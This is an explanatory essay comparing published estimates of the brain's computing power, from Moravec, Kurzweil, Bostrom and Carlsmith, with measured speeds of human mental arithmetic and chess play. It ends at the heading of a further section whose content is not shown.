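# Mental Arithmetic and Estimates of the Brain's Computing Power

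## The two speeds being compared

Since the early days of electronic computing, people have tried to estimate how fast a computer would have to be to do what a human brain does. These brain-compute estimates are given in operations per second, where an operation is something as simple as adding or multiplying two numbers. A common estimate today is about 10^15, or a million billion. Forecasters want such a figure because computer speeds are public and have grown fairly steadily for decades, so anyone who knows the brain's equivalent speed can roughly predict when computers will reach it.

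Human arithmetic seems surprisingly slow beside that number. An educated adult multiplying 47 by 86 without paper needs many seconds and may well get it wrong. The best mental calculators, multiplying eight-digit numbers in competition, complete roughly eight single-digit steps a second. If a brain can perform the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second, it could perform roughly a hundred trillion in the time each of those steps takes. This mismatch could be a reason to distrust the estimates, or a sign that brains are poorly suited to arithmetic. Both speeds need a unit and a size before either interpretation is worth much.

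### Operations, instructions and synapses

Computers store most of the numbers they calculate with in a format called floating point, as a string of significant digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. One addition or multiplication of two such numbers is a floating-point operation, and FLOP/s is the number of these a machine does each second. A single high-end chip of the kind AI companies bought in the mid-2020s does about 10^15 FLOP/s when each number is only 16 binary digits long.

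Older estimates use MIPS, millions of instructions per second. The Yale economist William Nordhaus explains the measure in a 2002 draft, *The Progress of Computing*. An instruction is an order that a program gives to the processor, such as to add two numbers or move a "word" from one location to another. A word is the string of binary digits that the processor handles at once, which was 32 digits long on most personal computers at the time. The MIPS rating is the processor's clock rate divided by the number of clock cycles per instruction, then by one million. For example, a machine that executes 10 million instructions in two seconds has a rating of 5 MIPS.

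Nordhaus criticizes MIPS (millions of instructions per second) because it counts a division the same as an addition, though division takes far more work, and a short word the same as a long one. He likens it to judging an engine by its revolutions per minute and ignoring its speed, fuel economy and safety. For many published ratings, testers ran a standard program on the new machine and on an older one, the VAX 11-780, and reported the ratio of their speeds instead of counting instructions. The VAX was rated at exactly 1 MIPS by convention. These defects are tolerable here because the speeds being compared differ by factors of a hundred trillion, and treating one instruction as roughly one floating-point operation makes little difference on that scale.

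A neuron is a nerve cell that collects signals from other neurons and, when their sum is large enough, sends a brief electrical impulse down its output fibre. A synapse is the junction where that fibre meets another neuron, and the arrival of one impulse at one synapse is a synaptic event. Each event slightly raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a hundred trillion or more synapses. Many estimates of the brain's computing power count synaptic events per second and treat each as one or a few operations, on the reasoning that weighting an input by a strength and adding it to a running sum closely resembles one multiplication and one addition.

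### The estimates

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998) by scaling up from the needs of robot vision. *Artificial Stupidity*, a paper about the human limits that designers might build into machines, gives the same figure alongside one from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who estimated from the number of synapses that the brain uses at most about 10^17 operations per second. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on the future of technology, gave a range of 10^14 to 10^16 in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

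The fullest treatment is Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith compared several ways of estimating the figure, gave 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s as the plausible range, and judged that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Unit used |
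|---|---|---|
| Moravec | about 10^14 | instructions (100 million MIPS) |
| Kurzweil | 10^14 to 10^16 | calculations |
| Bostrom | at most about 10^17 | operations |
| Carlsmith | 10^13 to 10^17, with 10^15 more likely than not enough | FLOP/s |

These estimates measure slightly different things. Bostrom's is an upper limit on what the brain uses, while Carlsmith's is a speed that would be enough for a computer to do the brain's work, however the brain itself does it. The estimates also vary widely, with the top of Carlsmith's range ten thousand times the bottom. The working value below is 10^15, the middle of that range.

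### Calculating by hand and in the head

The natural unit for human calculation is the digit step, a single-digit addition or multiplication within a longer problem. Schoolchildren learn these steps by heart, and every standard method of long addition or multiplication breaks down into them.

Educated adults recall most single-digit products in about a second and get a few in every hundred wrong. They are slower and less accurate on 7 × 8 than on 2 × 3. Mixed problems take longer. *More Than Just Anxiety*, a study of mathematics and the choice of university course, gave people two minutes to solve as many of 40 problems as they could mentally. The problems mixed all four operations on numbers of one to three digits, with and without carrying, and the study analyzed the scores of 729 people who skipped none. Finishing required an average of one answer every three seconds, and the easiest problems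 needed only one single-digit operation.

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) uses as its baseline a person with pencil and paper who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. The addition takes five digit steps, ignoring carries, or about 0.7 per second. The multiplication takes 25 digit multiplications and 24 additions of the results, or about 0.6 steps per second, so the pace per step is nearly the same for both tasks. At the multiplication pace, finding the product of 47 and 86, with its four multiplications and three additions, would take eleven or twelve seconds on paper. Doing it mentally would probably be no quicker, because the person also has to remember the partial results.

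Before adding machines became common, firms paid a premium for "lightning calculators", clerks who could add columns of figures quickly. In 1909 the Burroughs company published a comparison in which a clerk took nine minutes to do by hand what the same clerk did in a minute and a half on one of its adding machines. Burroughs had a commercial interest in the result, but a sixfold advantage is plausible. Nordhaus later estimated that computers had improved on the performance of manual calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard used.

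Competitive calculators are much faster than clerks. Mental calculation has had regular international contests since the 2000s. World Mental Calculation's *Memoriad 2024* (2024) reports that 121 calculators from 20 countries took part in one of them, Memoriad, in the United Arab Emirates in November 2024, with events in both calculation and memory. A rival contest, the Mental Calculation World Cup, has a harder format. In 2024, the Indian teenager Aaryan Shukla set its best scores on record in multiplication, square roots and calendar dates. He scored 25 in multiplication, compared with 20 for the Japanese calculator Tomohiro Iseda in 2018. Mind Matters, a commentary site, also credits Shukla with breaking six records in one day in Dubai, and with adding a hundred four-digit numbers in about 30 seconds. That requires 99 additions of four digits each, or about 13 digit steps per second.

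World Mental Calculation's 2019 article *Fastest Possible Processing Speed of the Human Brain*, which is followed by a discussion among competitors, is the most useful collection of timings for comparing events. At the time, Jeonghee Lee of South Korea held the record for adding ten ten-digit numbers, at ten seconds, and Marc Jornet Sanz of Spain had just multiplied ten pairs of eight-digit numbers in 162.3 seconds. One reader gives the record for multiplying pairs of five-digit numbers as 5.94 seconds per product. The person at the desk needs 80 seconds, so the champion is 13 times as fast, even without paper.

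Flash anzan, a Japanese event in which contestants use an imagined abacus to add numbers that flash on a screen one after another, is faster than any of these. A competitor in the discussion points to a video of a Japanese class adding fifteen three-digit numbers in 1.85 seconds. The site's author counts this as 13 additions of three digits each, because the first number only has to be read and the last addition can happen after the clock stops.

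| Task | Time | Digit steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two five-digit numbers on paper | 80 s | 0.6 |
| Adding two five-digit numbers on paper | 7 s | 0.7 |
| Multiplying two eight-digit numbers (Sanz, average of ten) | 16.23 s | 8 |
| Multiplying two five-digit numbers (record) | 5.94 s | 8 |
| Adding ten ten-digit numbers (Lee) | 10 s | 9 |
| Adding a hundred four-digit numbers (Shukla) | about 30 s | 13 |
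| Adding fifteen three-digit numbers, flash anzan | 1.85 s | 21 |

The counts leave out carries, so the true rates are all somewhat higher. The fastest group, a classroom of abacus prodigies with years of training, is about 35 times as fast as the slowest, an adult working with a pencil.

The top of the table calls for some caution because the people in it are very few and come from contests that select for speed. *Benchmarking the human brain against computational architectures* (2023) found only four people, even among expert calculators, who could split large numbers into their prime factors without notepaper. It timed them from the moment the number appeared on the screen until they pressed a button to submit the solution. Contest times also include some reading and typing, so the calculation itself must be a bit faster than they suggest.

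### One product, step by step

Sanz's record is worth examining because the standard method for such products is public and its steps are easy to count. World Mental Calculation gives 56,025,884 × 83,169,091 as an example of the problems used. On paper, most people would write out eight rows of partial products and add them up. Mental calculators use cross-multiplication, which works out the answer one column at a time from the right, without those rows.

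The last digit of the answer comes from the last digits of the two numbers, 4 × 1 = 4. For the tens column, the calculator multiplies every pair of digits whose place values multiply to ten. These are the 8 of the first number with the 1 of the second, and the 4 of the first with the 9 of the second. The products add up to 8 + 36 = 44, so the calculator writes 4 and carries 4. The hundreds column has three pairs, 8 × 1, 8 × 9 and 4 × 0, which add up to 80. The carried 4 makes 84, so the calculator writes 4 and carries 8. The number of pairs per column rises to eight in the middle, where the running total reaches 184, then falls to one, 5 × 8, at the left-hand end. The answer is 4,659,621,844,751,444.

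Each of the eight digits in one number is multiplied once by each of the eight in the other, which takes 64 multiplications. Adding up the products takes another 63 steps, for a total of 127. Sanz averaged 16.23 seconds, so the rate is 7.8 steps per second. Each addition could arguably count as two steps, since the number being added usually has two digits, as in 8 + 36 or 191 + 24. That would bring the total to 190 steps and the rate to nearly 12 per second.

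In 16.23 seconds, a computer running at 10^15 operations per second performs about 1.6 × 10^16 operations. That is 1.3 × 10^14 operations per digit step if there are 127 steps, or 8.5 × 10^13 if there are 190. Both figures are close to 10^14. From here on, "the gap" means this ratio between a brain-compute estimate and the rate of digit steps. If each operation could do one digit step, the computer would finish all ten of Sanz's products in about a trillionth of a second.

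The calculation is called "mental", but Sanz also had help from the screen. Competitors in these events can see the problem as they work, and one of them mentions in the discussion that they type, speak or write the result, so they need quick hands and eyes too. Cross-multiplication suits these conditions well. The sixteen digits of the two factors stay on the screen, and each digit of the answer is final once its column is complete, so a competitor who enters it immediately can then forget it. The competitor only has to remember a running total of at most three digits and which pair comes next. Someone who heard the two numbers once and had to give the whole answer at the end would have to remember far more and would surely be slower. Eight steps per second is therefore a rate for human multiplication under favourable conditions.

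### How the gap depends on the unit

The digit step is a convention, and other conventions give other ratios. Even under this convention, 64 multiplications is an upper limit. In the example above, each number contains a zero, so 15 of the 64 products are zero, and the second number contains two 1s, which make other products trivial. A calculator who knew the two-digit multiplication table by heart could treat each factor as four two-digit blocks and would need only 16 multiplications and 15 additions, though each step would be harder. The rate would then be about two steps per second and the ratio about 5 × 10^14. An observer cannot tell which method a champion is using.

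A modern processor can hold each eight-digit number in a 64-bit word and multiply the two in a single instruction. If a whole multiplication counts as one operation, Sanz performs one every 16 seconds and the ratio rises to 1.6 × 10^16. This is arguably the fairest comparison with FLOP/s, because a floating-point operation also handles numbers of several digits, up to about sixteen in the longer of the two common formats. Counting digit steps makes the person look faster relative to the computer, though the effect is smaller for addition. Lee's record amounts to nine additions of ten-digit numbers in ten seconds, which is close to one instruction per second, or a millionth of a MIPS. Moravec's 100 million MIPS is 10^14 times as much. This agrees with the figure for digit steps partly by luck, since Moravec's estimate is ten times lower than the working value, which offsets the effect of counting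 each ten-digit addition as one step.

Bits are a third possibility, and a treacherous one, because there are two ways to count them. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, and a choice among n such options carries log2 n bits. World Mental Calculation counts the bits in each intermediate step. There are 46 different sums of two digits if 4 + 5 and 5 + 4 are the same and all additions of zero count as one; the site rounds this to 50, which makes recalling a sum worth log2 50, or 5.64 bits. Recalling a product is worth the same. For each addition to the running total in a long multiplication it allows two digit sums and one carry, 15 bits in all, and the total for an eight-digit product is

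64 × 5.64 + 63 × 15.00 ≈ 1,306 bits,

or 80 bits per second at Sanz's speed. (The parts of the 15 are 5.64, 5.64 and 3.32, which actually come to 14.6. The corrected total is about 1,280 bits and the rate 79 per second.) On the same system Lee's additions run at 73 bits per second. The Cuban calculator Yusnier Viera, who named the weekday for 140 random dates in one minute, comes out at 61. The site sees in these figures some support for a ceiling of around 60 bits per second on human thought, which it takes from psychologists' work on how long people need to choose among options.

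These figures depend on a guess about method, so their closeness does not establish a law of nature. The figure for calendar dates assumes that the calculator looks up three codes and does two small additions, for a total of 26 bits. One competitor in the discussion has memorised 500 codes to skip an addition, which reduces the total to 22 bits per date. If Viera did the same, the rate for the 140 dates was 51 bits per second, though an onlooker would have seen no difference. The same uncertainty affects square roots. A reader who takes 20 seconds to find a root to eight significant digits calculates that the same method, at the record pace of six seconds, would need more than 100 bits per second. Astonished, the reader asks what the record holders are really doing. They may be thinking faster than anyone else or using a shorter method, and counting bits cannot show which.

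The second way of counting considers only the result, not the steps that produced it. Bastian Wiederhold, a neuroscientist in Munich, has since extended the site's analysis of calculation with newer records, including Shukla's. For memory contests, his *An introduction to memory competitions, records and techniques* (2025) estimates the smallest amount of information that could explain a performance, measured as the number of bits, or 0-or-1 choices, that a computer would have to save each second to match it. The estimate leaves out mental images, imagined walks and other memory techniques, so a decimal digit counts as log2 10, or 3.32 bits, however the competitor stores it. On this basis, Andrea Muzii, who memorised 80 digits in 9.75 seconds, took in 27 bits per second, and Don Michael Vickers, who memorised 45 out of 50 words in 12.77 seconds, took in 42.

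The same rule makes a multiplication look feeble. The answer to an eight-digit product has at most sixteen digits, or 53 bits, and Sanz needed 16.23 seconds to produce it, so the rate is 3.3 bits per second. Memory champions do much better over the same stretch of time. Wiederhold fitted a curve to the official memory records, in which the rate falls as the task gets longer:

R(T) ≈ 47.79 × T^(−0.36) bits per second,

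where T is the time spent memorising, in seconds. For 16 seconds the formula gives between 17 and 18 bits per second, about five times what the multiplication yields.

Calculators score lower than memorisers because of what the unit leaves out, not because their minds are slower. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), an article on brain-computer interfaces, defines the rate of task-relevant information as how much uncertainty a person can remove per second about the eventual outcome of a task. Which key a person presses counts because it changes the outcome, but pressing the same key a little harder does not. Measured this way, human performance in tasks as different as typing and perception is around 10 bits per second. Copying out a sixteen-digit number scores higher than calculating one because the intermediate steps of the calculation don't count. A running total of 184 in the middle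 of a multiplication, for example, is left out because it is never typed as such, even though producing it took eight multiplications and eight additions.

Comparing bits with operations requires one more convention, which Moravec supplied when comparing old computers with new. As Nordhaus describes it, each operation counts as delivering one 32-bit word, roughly a nine-digit number. 10^15 operations per second is then 3.2 × 10^16 bits per second. With this conversion, all the measures of Sanz's record can be listed in one table.

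| Unit | Sanz's rate per second | Ratio to a brain at 10^15 operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Digit steps, each two-digit addition counted as two | 11.7 | 8.5 × 10^13 |
| Digit steps | 7.8 | 1.3 × 10^14 |
| Bits handled in the steps | 80 | 4 × 10^14 |
| Bits in the answer | 3.3 | 10^16 |
| Whole products | 0.06 | 1.6 × 10^16 |

The digit step is the best of these units for asking what a brain's operations are doing during a sum. Unlike bits in the answer, it counts the work inside the calculation, and it relies less on guesses about how many possibilities the person calculating was choosing among. It also gives one of the smallest ratios, so using it does not exaggerate the puzzle.

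The estimate of the brain's computing power is much less certain than anything about Sanz. The gap is about 10^12 operations per digit step if the brain performs 10^13 operations per second, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, and about 10^16 if it performs 10^17. The choice of person changes the gap less. At the working value of 10^15 operations per second, the gap falls to 5 × 10^13 for the flash anzan class and rises to 1.6 × 10^15 for the adult with pencil and paper. Even with the fastest class and the lowest estimate, it is about 500 billion operations per digit.

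## The view that arithmetic is an unfair test

Moravec knew how slowly people calculate but saw no conflict with his estimate of the brain's computing power. He thought the brain was immensely powerful at seeing, moving and dealing with other people, but that arithmetic used this power very poorly. On this view, the gap between the estimate and people's arithmetic speed shows how badly the brain suits arithmetic and is no reason to revise the estimate. Moravec could argue this because he had derived his estimate from vision, which people do well, rather than from a task they find difficult.

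### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it better than most of the nervous system, and engineers had already written robot vision programs that do a similar job. The optic nerve, which carries the retina's output to the brain, has about a million fibres. Each fibre reports on one small patch of the image, signalling a difference in brightness across the patch (an edge) or over time (a movement). The retina seems to process about ten such images per second. From his experience with robots, Moravec put the cost of detecting one edge or movement at about 100 computer instructions. The retina's work therefore comes to

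1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times per second = 10^9 instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, which he gives as roughly 100,000 times that of the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much work for its size, matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

The figure for the retina is much firmer than the scaling. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called the scaling a risky extrapolation that would have to serve until something better came along. *The Universal Robot* (1991) gave the same figure for the retina, a billion computations per second, but only ten trillion for the whole brain, a tenth of the later estimate. By Moravec's count, the brain has 100 billion neurons and the retina 100 million, so scaling by neurons instead of volume would give 10^12 instructions per second,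 a hundredth of the later estimate. Volume is probably the better guide, since a typical neuron in the cortex has far more synapses than one in the retina.

The estimate also assumes very efficient programs, which reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons achieves together. It allows 10^14 instructions per second for 100 billion neurons, or 1,000 for each, and Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, doubts that this is enough to simulate a real neuron. *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000) concedes that programs working at an even coarser grain, though possibly extremely hard to devise, might need much less computing. Multiplication is an extreme case, because a processor can produce Sanz's answer in one instruction without reproducing anything that happens in Sanz's head.

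### Why people make slow computers

Moravec's 1998 paper rates animals and machines by the smallest universal computer that could imitate them. A universal computer can carry out any computation, given the right program and enough time and memory. He estimated that one running at 100 million MIPS could think like a person or imitate any other computer of its size. A person cannot imitate the machine, because people do general-purpose calculation at less than a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction per second. The machine is at least 10^14 times faster. Moravec himself stated this gap in a diagram caption, to illustrate how specialised people are.

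A person with pencil, paper and a list of instructions is also a universal machine, since they can work through any program by hand, however slowly. Moravec estimates that a universal machine needs ten or more times the resources of a machine built for one task. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, suggests that the ratio can be higher. By Moravec's count, its special chips processed chess moves as fast as a 3-million-MIPS computer, while its general-purpose power was about 1,000 MIPS, so it was 3,000 times as powerful at chess as at everything else. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, explains the advantage in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999). One chip dealt with a position in about ten clock cycles, while a general-purpose computer needs up to 40,000 instructions.

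Building a task into the circuits can therefore save a factor of thousands. That is still a tiny part of 10^14, so Moravec also attributes the slowness of human arithmetic to the way neurons are wired. Designers build computers to do arithmetic with as few switching operations as possible. Moravec says a person uses tens of billions of neurons in the visual and motor systems to process about one digit per second. He imagines a mad computer designer who rewires the same brain into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations per second. Together they would do 10^12 calculations per second, which he estimates is a million times the speed of early computers.

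The numbers are rough but not absurd. With 100 billion neurons available, each circuit gets ten. Two neurons of the simplest textbook kind can add one column of binary digits with its carry, so ten could add two five-digit binary numbers. A decimal digit needs only four binary digits. The rewired brain could then do about 10^12 single-digit additions per second instead of one, so the wiring alone could account for most of the gap. A slow calculator can evidently contain the parts of a very fast one, but Moravec assumes the number and speed of those parts, so the example can't confirm them.

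Moravec expects the brain's wiring to favour work other than arithmetic because of how the brain evolved. He notes that human ancestors depended on seeing and moving to survive for hundreds of millions of years, and that large parts of the brain became efficiently organised for these tasks. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People overlook their skill at perception because everyone has it, as do most animals, and before computers they had no competitor that showed how weak their reasoning was. His example from arithmetic is William Shanks, who spent several years calculating pi to 707 decimal places by hand, finished in 1873, and got every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a computer on a few months' trial passed a billion places. Moravec judged in 1991 that average computers were a million times more powerful than people at arithmetic, about equal to them at chess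 and theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perception and movement.

Written calculation is younger still, no more than about ten thousand years old. Moravec suggests that people do it with abilities that first served other purposes, recognising numerals much as their ancestors recognised berries and learning to multiply as villagers once learned to cook. These abilities suit arithmetic poorly, because missing one digit can ruin a whole calculation, whereas a gatherer who drops a berry loses only that berry. A clerk must also ignore the feel of the chair, the noise down the hall and any family worries, which Moravec thinks is harder than the sum itself. The older abilities do occasionally help. Someone doing long division can use a sense of proportion to guess the next digit, while a mechanical calculator has to subtract repeatedly.

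Moravec's two essays from 2000 give different explanations for why people are slow at arithmetic. According to *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, tens of billions of neurons work inefficiently on the sum, while according to *Ripples and Puddles*, a tiny part of the brain's activity does the sum and the rest gets in the way. The explanations disagree about how much of the brain's activity goes into the calculation, and Moravec does not choose between them.

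Training is a small test of the evolutionary explanation. If people calculate slowly only because the brain has had no time to organise itself for arithmetic, years of practice should help a great deal. Practice does help, but even the flash anzan class is only about 35 times as fast as an adult with a pencil, which closes very little of the gap. The evolutionary explanation must therefore also assume that learning can adjust the brain's connections but can't come close to rebuilding them into adding circuits. That seems likely, though Moravec doesn't argue for it.

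Moravec's best-known image is a "landscape of human competence" that includes all human skills. Arithmetic and rote memorisation lie in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computers are a rising flood that covered the lowlands around 1950 and had reached the foothills by the time he was writing. He expected it to cover the peaks within another fifty years. The image also explains a mistake by the first AI researchers, who judged human ability by arithmetic, where it is weakest. They saw computers do the arithmetic of thousands of clerks and assumed that the same machines, properly programmed, could reason and see just as impressively.

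### Kurzweil's slow neurons

Kurzweil reached a higher figure by counting synapses. In a magazine column, *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* (1992), he allowed for 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, all working at once, and 200 computations per second at every connection:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

This is 200 times Moravec's estimate. The Ricoh RN100, a specialised neural computer of the time, processed 128 million connections per second, so by this estimate it was about 150 million times slower than a brain. Kurzweil gave the same figure for the brain in *The Singularity*, on the website Edge, and expected that a thousand dollars would eventually buy that much computing.

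By 2005 Kurzweil was relying more on functional estimates, which start from a program that does the job of one region of the brain. He reused Moravec's calculation for the retina, taking the brain to be 75,000 times as heavy as the part of the retina that processes images, and added two more. Lloyd Watts, a neuroscientist who builds computer models of hearing, had estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10^11 calculations per second. The regions responsible contain at least 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain would need about 10^14. A simulation of 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum at the University of Texas needed 10^8 calculations per second, or 10^4 per neuron, which gives 10^15 for 100 billion neurons. Kurzweil took the similar results as support for the method and used 10^16 to be on the safe side. For a simulation that followed the internal workings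 of every neuron, at 1,000 calculations per synaptic event, he allowed 10^19.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Kurzweil scaled up the hearing and cerebellum figures by the number of neurons but the retina figure by weight. Scaling the retina figure by neurons too gives 10^12, a thousandth of the figure from the cerebellum.

None of these derivations involves sums, and the 1992 column does not discuss mental arithmetic. Its closest remark is about chess. Kurzweil writes that people have neither the precise memory nor the mental speed to search through possible moves as a computer does. A computer typically examines between a million and a billion positions before each move, while a person has time for a few dozen at most. A master manages by memorising about 50,000 situations and recognising which of them the board most resembles. In 2005 he added that a neuron takes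 about five milliseconds to reset after firing, so even a considered judgement has time for only hundreds or thousands of cycles, rather than billions. The brain compensates by running up to a hundred trillion connections at once. He used this to explain why people are good at recognising patterns, but did not consider whether it also explains why they are bad at multiplication.

His figures do make the question more exact. Sanz took about 0.13 seconds per digit step, or roughly 26 cycles at 200 per second, which is not slow for a single neuron. In that time, a brain running at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second would perform 2.6 × 10^15 of them. That total is 26 cycles multiplied by the hundred trillion connections working in parallel, so the question is why so much parallel machinery contributes so little to working out a product.

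Kurzweil later ranked logic low among human strengths, much as Moravec does in his map. In an interview with O'Keefe (2013), *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, he said that computers would already be superior to people if logical thinking were the essence of intelligence, and that the remaining human advantage was emotional. This ranking does not explain how fast or slow people are at each ability.

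### Deep Blue as a yardstick

Moravec did offer one check on his estimate from outside perception, and it came from chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second in 1997. Chess programs on ordinary computers averaged about 16,000 instructions per position, so its speed was equivalent to

200,000,000 × 16,000 = 3.2 × 10^12 instructions per second,

or about 3 million MIPS. This is 1/30 of the 100 million MIPS that Moravec attributed to a brain. Deep Blue won the match by a single point, so he treated the two players as nearly equal. It was plausible, he thought, that Kasparov could apply his brain to the strange problems of chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and the match therefore supported the estimate from the retina. A caption in *Power and Presence* (1998), the online companion to a chapter of his book, adds that hardly anyone else could play so efficiently.

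Moravec got the 1/30, which nobody had measured, by dividing Deep Blue's speed by the estimate he wanted to test, and then judged the result plausible. Other estimates pass the same test. Deep Blue's speed is also uncertain, because Hsu's figure of up to 40,000 instructions per position would make the machine equivalent to 8 million MIPS, or 1/12 of Moravec's estimate for the brain.

| Brain-compute estimate | Operations per second | Kasparov's efficiency, at 16,000 instructions per position | At 40,000 |
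|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec in 1991 | 10^13 | 32% | 80% |
| Moravec in 1998 | 10^14 | 3.2% | 8% |
| Working value | 10^15 | 0.32% | 0.8% |
| Kurzweil in 1992 | 2 × 10^16 | 0.016% | 0.04% |
| Bostrom's upper limit | 10^17 | 0.0032% | 0.008% |

An efficiency of 80 per cent would be surprising in a game that early humans never played. Any of the other efficiencies might seem plausible, and they differ by a factor of up to 10,000.

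A deeper problem with using a machine's speed as a yardstick is that the speed a machine needs depends on its program. Deep Blue used alpha-beta pruning, a method that drops a move as soon as the search finds one reply that refutes it. Hsu writes that at close to 40 billion positions per move, pruning speeds up the search by up to 40 billion times. Without it, a machine might have needed 10^23 instructions per second to play the same moves. By Moravec's reasoning, Kasparov would then have been playing at more than a billion times the capacity of his own brain. A machine's speed gives only an upper limit on the computing that a skill requires, and a better program lowers that limit.

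Playing strength also depends on more than speed. The 1996 version of Deep Blue was level with Kasparov after four games, then lost the last two once he had found its weaknesses. Before the rematch, the team could have made the machine two to four times faster with more work on its software, but chose to improve its knowledge of chess instead. The time allowed matters too. Hsu reports that Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, lost to a PC program 4.5 to 1.5 in fast games but beat the same program 1.5 to 0.5 at the normal pace. Moravec's method would therefore assign Anand's brain two different efficiencies, depending on the pace of play. AI Impacts points out in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* that Deep Blue could have won the six-game rematch without being the better player overall, and gives 2006 as the year the best machine's rating passed the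 best human's.

Programmers have since greatly lowered the limit. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) describes an experiment with Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016. On a known computer, the program had an Elo rating of 3,302 when it examined about 17.5 million positions per move. Elo is the standard rating scale for chess, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. The experimenter made the program play a copy of itself that had half as much computing, noted how many points the weaker copy lost, and repeated the halving twelve times. The loss was 14 points at the first halving and 335 at the last.

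The experimenter puts Kasparov's 1997 rating at 2,860. Stockfish rated 2,802 when it examined 68,300 positions per move and 2,977 when it examined 136,500, so it needed a number of positions between those two to match him. Deep Blue examined about 300,000 to 600,000 times as many per move. The games used to set the starting rating averaged 22.5 seconds per move, and at that pace Stockfish would have to examine 3,000 to 6,000 positions per second. At Moravec's figure of 16,000 instructions per position, that takes 50 to 100 MIPS. Benchmarks of old machines suggest that this is about right, since a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 examines 6,200 positions per second with the same program.

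The experimenter concludes that a good home computer of 1997 could have played at Kasparov's level with this software. The way processor speeds are matched to years could be wrong by a factor of a few, since old machines had less memory and need a specially adapted version of the program. The ratings also come from games between programs, so they translate only roughly into human ratings. Even a tenfold error would make little difference to a comparison with Deep Blue. The result fits newspaper columnist Mark Rubery's remark in *Mark Rubery Chess* (2024) that the top programs, running on a smartphone, would comfortably beat Deep Blue.

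If the brain runs at 100 million MIPS, Kasparov's efficiency at chess now comes out at between one in a million and one in two million. The figure has fallen from 1/30 because programmers have written better chess software since 1997. The 1/30 therefore reflected the software of the day, and the match doesn't support Moravec's estimate. It doesn't refute the estimate either, because someone who found 1/30 plausible for such an unnatural game can also accept one in a million. Moravec had in effect done so in 1991, when he judged average computers equal to people at chess and a million times weaker at perception.

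### What would count as a fair test

The main objection to this view is that the adjustment is so easy to make. Moravec bases his estimate on vision, which people are very good at. He explains Kasparov's shortfall against it by supposing that his brain works at 1/30 efficiency in chess, and the vastly larger shortfall in arithmetic by saying that sums are unnatural. Someone who believed that the brain performs 10^20 operations per second could give the same explanations, adding only that arithmetic is a million times more unnatural than Moravec supposed. Human performance can't be evidence for an estimate if no performance, however poor, could lower it.

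The best reply is to decide which tasks are fair before looking at how well people do them. Moravec's writings suggest two criteria. The first is whether a skill is old in evolutionary terms, judged by whether most animals have it and whether children acquire it without lessons. The second is whether the brain has circuits that do the task and little else, as the retina does for detecting edges and movement. Biologists can investigate both without measuring how well people perform. Vision and walking meet both criteria, but long multiplication meets neither, because it is only a few thousand years old and people who never go to school do not learn it.

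This makes the view respectable, but the same reasoning excludes chess, which is only about 1,500 years old and which no part of the brain evolved to play. Anyone who excuses arithmetic on these grounds can't use chess to support the estimate, so Moravec would have had to give up the comparison with Deep Blue even if nobody had ever written a better program. Excusing arithmetic also means it can't support a high or a low estimate, because slow sums are then equally compatible with a brain that performs 10^12 operations per second and one that performs 10^17.

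Evolutionary age also has problems as a criterion for a fair test. If the brain performs 10^14 operations per second, the best chess player's efficiency is about 10^-6, and the best multiplier's, at eight digit steps per second, is about 10^-13. Arithmetic is older than chess, yet the brain seems to be ten million times less efficient at it. Some of that difference may disappear if chess programs come to need less computation, whereas the computation needed for an eight-digit product can hardly be reduced further. Reading is a clearer example, because it is about as recent as written arithmetic, yet educated adults read around four words per second with little effort.

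Reading and chess can draw more on older abilities than arithmetic can. Readers and chess masters rely heavily on recognising patterns, which the visual system does quickly and in parallel. Recognition also helps with multiplication, since people know that 7 × 8 is 56 without working it out, but in a longer multiplication they still have to take the steps one after another and keep track of the total. A better criterion than a skill's age is therefore whether the skill can use brain circuits that suit it, whatever those circuits evolved for. This criterion also better explains why arithmetic is an unfair test, and psychologists and neuroscientists can check it by studying which parts of the brain people use for sums and what slows each step.

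Moravec's estimate could be proved wrong if the criterion were fixed in advance. The retina is ancient and its circuits are specialised, so nobody who accepts his argument could call the retina an unfair test. If engineers wrote a program that did everything a retina does at 10 MIPS instead of 1,000, his figure for the whole brain would fall a hundredfold, to 10^12 instructions per second. If the retina turned out to do much more than detect edges and movement, the figure would rise.

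## The view that the estimates describe a sufficient computer

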